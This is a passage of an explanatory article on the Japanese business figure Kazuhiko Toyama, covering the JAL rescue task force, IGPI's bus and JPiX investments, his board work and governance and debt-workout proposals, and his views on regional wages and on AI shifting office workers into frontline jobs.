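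On 24 November Maehara formally accepted the task force's finding that JAL's debts exceeded its assets, as *JAL's Debts Exceed Assets; Transport Minister Acknowledges* (2009) records. The task force estimated the shortfall at 250 billion yen or more, while the court plan put it at 959.2 billion, partly because the court procedure revalued JAL's assets. In October the press had already reported a shortfall of up to 8.8 billion dollars, roughly 800 billion yen, if JAL were liquidated. The task force seems to have correctly identified the changes JAL needed but greatly underestimated their cost.

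### Buses in a region short of drivers

IGPI had more control over the companies it bought for itself. From 2009 it built up a bus group, Michinori, starting in the Tohoku region of northern Japan. Toyama had dealt with buses before, at Kyushu Sangyo Kotsu. But the IRCJ's companies had always had too many employees, while the Tohoku bus companies had too few drivers, so cutting jobs could not rescue them. Young people had left for Tokyo, and both workers and passengers were dwindling. This experience later led Toyama to argue that local (L) and global (G) economies work differently.

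The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 hit the group hard. Its buses carried people away from the area around the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant. In 2020 Muraoka wrote that IGPI's investment business, with Michinori at its centre, had produced steady results, but gave no profit figures. Michinori has lasted and spread beyond Tohoku, which is evidence that IGPI could keep buses running and find the money to buy more, but doesn't show that the investment earned a good return.

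### Owning companies without a planned sale

The IGPI group set up JPiX in 2020 to make long-term investments of this kind on a larger scale. In his February slides, *AX（AIトランスフォーメーション）・ホワイトカラー消滅時代の働き方*, Toyama (2026) describes JPiX as a company that invests without assuming it will later sell. JPiX's president, Jun Matsumoto, also chairs Michinori.

The JPiX group's businesses include five bus groups in Iwate, Fukushima, Tochigi and Ibaraki, the Sado Kisen ferry company, the Shonan Monorail and the operator of Nanki-Shirahama Airport. They also include the Urashima hotel business in Wakayama and manufacturers such as Kuroda Precision. JPiX divides its work into transport, hospitality, specialised manufacturing and medical businesses, and has teams that help with management and technology across all four.

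Seventeen outside institutions hold a special class of JPiX shares without voting rights, while the IGPI group holds all the voting shares. The institutions include regional banks such as Iyo, Gunma and Higo, the insurers Sompo Japan and MS&AD, Japan Post Bank, the telecoms company KDDI, the railway company JR East, and the Development Bank of Japan, which had opposed the task force's plan for JAL.

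Having no sale date makes it easier for an owner to make investments that pay off slowly. Suppose a bus company spends 1 billion yen on a new depot and better training, and this adds 120 million yen a year from the fourth year onwards. At a discount rate of 8 percent, the extra cash is worth about 1.2 billion yen today, so the investment is worth making. An owner who has to sell after three years will have received nothing by then and recovers the money only if the buyer believes the forecast, while a permanent owner doesn't need to convince a buyer.

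But a sale also tests a rescue, because an outside buyer with money at stake decides what the rescue was worth. The IRCJ faced this test whenever it sold a company. JPiX can go for decades without one, and may meanwhile keep a business that is not improving. Toyama's doubts about permanent public funds apply only loosely to JPiX, which is privately controlled and has a different purpose, but the temptation to put off a sale is much the same.

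The outside investors also depend heavily on IGPI's judgment. Because JPiX does not plan to sell its companies, they must rely on dividends or find someone to take over their shares. A regional bank that also lends to one of JPiX's companies would be both lender and part-owner, the combination that had worried Yokoyama at the IRCJ. JPiX has five outside directors, but the IGPI group holds all the votes and so decides whether they stay.

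## Company boards, government councils and his views on work and AI

Toyama has also been an outside director at several large companies that IGPI did not own. An outside director is a board member who supervises the company's managers but does not work for the company.

| Company | Business | Toyama on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Omron | sensors and factory controls | in 2011; had left its nomination committee by November 2017 |
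| Tokyo Electric Power | electricity | at some time before October 2020 |
| Panasonic | electronics | before October 2020 and in October 2023 |
| Mercari | online marketplace for used goods | in 2025 |

The Omron dates come from the company and from Toyama himself. The others come from speaker profiles by the transport ministry, JTTRI and the conference GRIC, which show that he held a seat at the time but not when he took it or left it. Such profiles can also be out of date, and GRIC's still lists him as IGPI's chief executive five years after he handed that post to Muraoka.

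The transport ministry's profile also lists him as a vice-chair of Keizai Doyukai, an association of business executives. He had become chair of the Japan Association of Corporate Directors by October 2023.

### Starting with the chief executive

Toyama thought most large Japanese companies, not just the banks, were stuck in a model that no longer worked. They hired graduates in bulk, kept them for life and promoted them by seniority. He did not expect people who had risen through that system to dismantle it from below. In the IGPI Group conversation, he says everyone in a company watches who will become its head, so changing how the company picks that person changes the whole organisation at once.

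Toyama's work as a board member is best documented at Omron. Hisao Sakuta became its president in 2003, the first from outside the founding family, through what he called an unspoken understanding with his predecessor. Sakuta wanted a fairer and more visible process for the next handover. In December 2006 Omron set up a committee to advise on it, chaired by an outside director. In a conversation published in Omron's 2011 annual report, Sakuta and Toyama, who by then chaired the committee, explain how it worked.

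Sakuta began listing possible successors about two years before the decision and asked other directors for their views. He gave Toyama profiles of the few who remained, and Toyama described the kind of leader who would suit Omron at different stages. In December 2010 Sakuta submitted the final names and asked for a judgment in time for a January announcement. The choice was Yoshihito Yamada, who was 49 and came from the healthcare business, one of Omron's smaller divisions. Toyama had seen many managers freeze in a crisis, so he gave some weight to Yamada's recovery from a risky neck operation.

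Toyama was therefore checking a choice that the sitting president had largely shaped. He said that outside directors have very little contact with the candidates, and that a committee that exists only as a formality ends up endorsing an arbitrary appointment.

Toyama (2017) later asked for much more in *Opinion Statement for the Council of Experts*, writing that outside directors should watch potential candidates for chief executive for at least three years, and that choosing and testing a successor could take almost ten years. He based this on Omron and on his part in appointing more than 50 chief executives since joining the IRCJ.

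Omron's next succession came closer to that standard. According to its *Integrated Report 2023*, the committee discussed it every year for several years, met the candidates repeatedly and used an outside assessment. Toyama had left by then, so others deserve the credit. Yamada, the earlier choice, stayed for 12 years, though nobody can say how the other candidates would have done.

### Governance and the sale of weak businesses

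Toyama submitted the 2017 opinion to a council that reviews Japan's corporate governance code, and he wanted more listed companies to follow Omron's example. Under the code, which is not a statute, a company complies with each principle or explains why it does not. Toyama considers governance reform the most successful institutional reform of the Abe government's economic programme, but a company can set up a nomination committee to comply with such a code without taking the committee seriously.

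In January 2020 he wrote an opinion for METI on what a reformed board should do, *事業ポートフォリオ経営の重要性に関する意見書* (Toyama, 2020). He argued that a company should sell a business once that business can no longer earn its cost of capital, the return investors require for the risk. Most companies waited until the business was losing money.

Suppose a division uses 100 billion yen of capital and earns 4 billion a year, while investors require an 8 percent return. The division makes a profit, but it is worth only 4/0.08, or 50 billion yen, to its owner. A stronger competitor that could earn 6 billion from it would value it at 75 billion. Selling at any price in between would leave both companies better off. If the owner waits until the division makes losses, the price falls and the buyer will probably insist on job cuts.

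Toyama said that employees gain most from an early sale. He had directed many late withdrawals and seen the damage they did to people's lives. He said staff resist a sale because their skills and standing are specific to one company and they cannot tell how a new owner will treat them. He called a sale a kind of group job change, and wanted companies to train and grade people by standards that the outside market recognises.

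His experience is good evidence that selling a business late does harm. It is weaker evidence for his claim that selling early requires no layoffs, since most of the companies he rescued were already in trouble. In the example, the competitor's extra 2 billion yen might come from better products, but also from merging two sales forces. Most of his proposals, such as setting clear criteria for withdrawal and publishing each business's return on capital, needed no new law.

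### Letting a majority of lenders decide

Toyama pointed out in 2004 that companies had nothing between a unanimous workout and a court procedure. In late 2022 a government panel considered a workout that a majority could approve. Japan's bar federation raised several concerns about it.

Toyama (2022), in *第3回私的整理法制検討分科 追加コメント*, accepted that many of these concerns were reasonable but opposed trying to settle them all in advance. He argued that lenders could still protect themselves by applying for court insolvency proceedings, and that rescue cases differ so much that the real problems would turn up in unexpected places. He also noted that trustees and courts had worked out much of Japan's current reorganisation practice under pressure, before parliament wrote it into law. He wanted a simple system that could then be improved through practice.

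Parliament passed such a law, known for short as the Early Business Recovery Act, on 6 June 2025. The background was a rise of more than 120 trillion yen in company debt since before the pandemic, according to Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Financial Debt Adjustment Procedures for Enterprises*. The act is due to take effect on 11 December 2026, as the lawyer Yonson Minami (2026) notes in *早期事業再生法の概要と今後の課題*.

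METI's *取りまとめ（案）* (2026), a working group's draft report, sets out the procedure. A company at risk of financial distress applies to an independent body that the minister has designated. If the body finds that the case qualifies, it asks the lenders to stop collecting. The company then submits a plan, which the body examines. Lenders holding three-quarters of the votes by value can approve the plan, and a court must confirm it. If one lender has three-quarters of the votes, a majority of the voting lenders must also agree. The plan can reduce only the unsecured part of financial debts, so suppliers keep their full claims, and the company does not have to announce the procedure.

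In the earlier example, a company owes 50, 30 and 20 billion yen to its main bank, bank B and bank C, and needs a cut of 40 percent. If none of the debt is secured, the main bank and bank B have 80 percent of the votes and can impose the cut on bank C, whose weakness would previously have limited everyone's cut to a tenth. Bank C still loses 8 billion yen, and if it can survive a loss of only 2 billion, it will need a rescue that the act does not provide. If bank B also refuses, the plan fails. The act would not have saved the JAL task force's plan either, since the largest lender was among those that opposed it.

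The result is more elaborate than Toyama wanted. It includes both an independent examiner and a court, and the working group considered private bonds, derivatives and finance leases one by one to decide which counted as financial debt. But the group also proposed a fairly open test for entering the procedure, which is closer to his approach. It would publish examples, such as a company likely to become unable to pay within two years, instead of fixing a definition in the regulations.

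Parliament also raised the effect on employees, which Toyama's comment had not dealt with. The company's plan must cover how likely the company is to win employees' cooperation and keep its skills and staff. Both houses passed resolutions asking the government to encourage talks with unions where jobs or conditions might change, and to make clear that the lenders' vote cannot alter employment terms.

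Toyama was one participant in a process that continued for three more years and through two more expert groups after his comment. The side he argued for won, but the record does not show how much his argument contributed.

### Adviser, owner and council member

IGPI stood to earn from much of this. During the governance reforms, it began letting its partners serve as independent directors. Easier company sales and debt workouts bring clients to an advisory firm like IGPI and give JPiX more companies to buy. IGPI had also worked with Tokyo Electric Power on the compensation scheme for the 2011 nuclear accident, so it already knew the company well when Toyama joined the board.

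His 2017 and 2022 opinions carried IGPI's name, so those two councils knew whom they were hearing from. The 2020 opinion on selling businesses gave only his own name. The 2017 opinion also partly answers this objection, although he was not replying to it. He wrote that few people have ever appointed a chief executive and that nobody understands the job without having done it. That is a reason to consult people like him, but also to hear from others who have nothing to sell.

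It counts in his favour that he was making the case about workouts in 2004, three years before IGPI existed. His position on wages could even cost the group money. He rejects the argument that a higher regional minimum wage would ruin small companies and the services they provide, and JPiX's bus companies would have to pay more too, although a large group can absorb the cost more easily than the small competitors it might later buy.

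### Short of drivers, supposedly short of jobs

Toyama's views on wages go back to the Tohoku bus companies, which could not find drivers even as people said the young were leaving for lack of jobs. His February 2026 slides present this contradiction as a quiz. A local employer complains that young people go to Tokyo because there is no work but, when asked about staffing, says the shortage is serious because there are so few young people. Toyama answers that the regions have jobs, but that these jobs produce too little per hour to pay well.

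The distinction between G and L industries came out of conversations with Nishiyama, who had noticed around 2008 that METI treated every industry as if it were manufacturing. G industries, such as cars and electronics, compete worldwide, while L industries, such as buses, shops and care, serve people nearby. Toyama had assumed that G industries were the larger part of the economy, but he now puts L industries at about 70 percent of it. He says his 2014 book on the subject, *なぜローカル経済から日本は甦るのか*, was one of the triggers for the government's regional policy.

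The "local economic sphere" also makes up about 90 percent of output, according to the slides. This figure seems to include everything except G industries in greater Tokyo, which would be 30 percent of 30 percent, or 9 percent. If so, "local" refers partly to a place in this figure, but to a type of industry in the other.

In Toyama's argument about pay, the hourly wage is roughly the value added per hour multiplied by the share that goes to workers. If a bus company adds 3,000 yen of value per hour worked and 60 percent goes to staff, it can pay 1,800 yen an hour. To pay 2,400 yen at the same share, it has to add 4,000 yen. Toyama's suggestions for raising value added include higher prices, automation and digital tools. When Japan had too many workers, producing the same amount with fewer people meant unemployment. He argues that this is no longer a problem now that workers are scarce, and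 that people should move to companies that make better use of their time.

This argument is persuasive about the shortage but harder to apply to buses. Each bus still needs a driver, and a shrinking town has fewer passengers every year. Raising fares or cutting half-empty services would increase value added per hour, but passengers would be worse off.

In an extract from the Chinese edition of his 2024 book *ホワイトカラー消滅*, which The Beijing News published as *日本传统白领工作正在消失？* (2026), Toyama calls for "advanced essential workers", whose skills and tools would make them two to four times as productive. His models are doctors and pilots. He also mentions skilled building workers who earn more than 50,000 yen a day, or about 13 million yen a year. But he says essential work pays badly partly because it has low barriers to entry, and doctors and pilots face very high ones. Better training might therefore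 raise a care worker's pay but still leave it far below a doctor's.

### The dispute over universities

In September 2014 the education ministry decided to convene experts on a new type of institution for practical vocational education. That year Toyama proposed dividing universities along the same lines as the economy. G-type universities would compete internationally, and L-type universities would prepare students for work in local industries.

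Many academics were angry. The economist Takenori Inoki (2015), in *高等教育における職業教育重視を考える*, criticised the ministry's plans more broadly, saying they gave the impression of a training centre combined with a staffing agency. An article in the magazine *College Management* (2016) objected on more practical grounds that European employers hire for existing skills, while Japanese employers hire for potential and train recruits themselves. Importing foreign vocational education without changing how companies hire would therefore be like transplanting an organ into a patient with the wrong blood type.

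Toyama (2015) acknowledged the backlash in notes for the government that December. He said he had wanted several measures of excellence instead of one ranking with the University of Tokyo at the top, and pointed to the respect for craftsmen in earlier centuries. But many of the people who taught at the universities he had in mind for L did not see equal respect in the letters G and L. He also partly shares the objection about hiring, since he wants companies to stop recruiting graduates in bulk.

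In *人文学不要言説の分析*, an analysis of Toyama's earlier book on AI and management, Hiroshi Ishiwata argues that Toyama takes the society that technology produces as given and asks only how to adapt to it efficiently. The humanities have no place in this approach because they start from the idea that people can change the structure of society. The criticism fits Toyama's arguments about universities, but it fits his work on insolvency and governance less well, since he spent years trying to change the rules in those fields.

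### AI and the movement of workers

Toyama expects AI to shrink office work while bus companies, care services and building sites remain short of workers. He therefore argues that office workers should move into these jobs and that AI should help frontline workers produce more. In an opinion for the labour ministry in early 2025, he wrote that sales administration, research and planning would need at most half their present staff, and perhaps only a quarter. He based this on his and his colleagues' use of AI and on what AI specialists had said at a government meeting, not on a study. He repeated the broader argument in his February 2026 talk, two weeks after publishing *日本経済AI成長戦略*, a book on AI and growth that the AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo supervised.

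METI's *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）について* (2026) offers a test. It projects the following for 2040:

| Work | Demand (million) | Supply (million) | Gap (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical | 10.4 | 14.8 | 4.4 surplus |
| Frontline | 32.8 | 30.2 | 2.6 shortage |
| Professional | 18.7 | 16.9 | 1.8 shortage |

The projected surplus of clerical workers supports Toyama's view. METI estimates that if AI advances faster, demand for these workers could fall to 6.8 million, less than half the 15.3 million expected without generative AI.

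The frontline figures are less favourable. About 2.1 million of the missing 2.6 million are factory workers, and transport has a small surplus of frontline staff. METI also expects no large shortage overall, while Toyama calls the shortage structural and permanent. His talk relied on a 2023 forecast by Recruit Works Institute. *College Management* (2023) explains that in this forecast, demand for labour holds up while the working-age population falls by 11 million by 2040. METI's projection assumes high investment, retraining and wide use of AI and robots, so it partly depends on Japan taking advice like his.

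Robots could weaken his argument more. He told the labour ministry that AI complements frontline workers rather than replacing them. Takuya Hoshino (2026), in *AIは誰の仕事を奪うのか*, estimates that software alone would leave care, building and driving short of workers in 2050. Hoshino estimates that adding AI-controlled machines would produce a surplus of 13.4 million workers across the economy and turn shortages in farming and haulage into surpluses. A forecaster quoted in *College Management* (2026) expects an overall surplus as early as 2040. In that case, some office workers who followed Toyama's advice would have moved into jobs that were soon to be automated.

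Neither the labour ministry opinion nor the February 2026 slides discuss AI safety or how governments should regulate AI.
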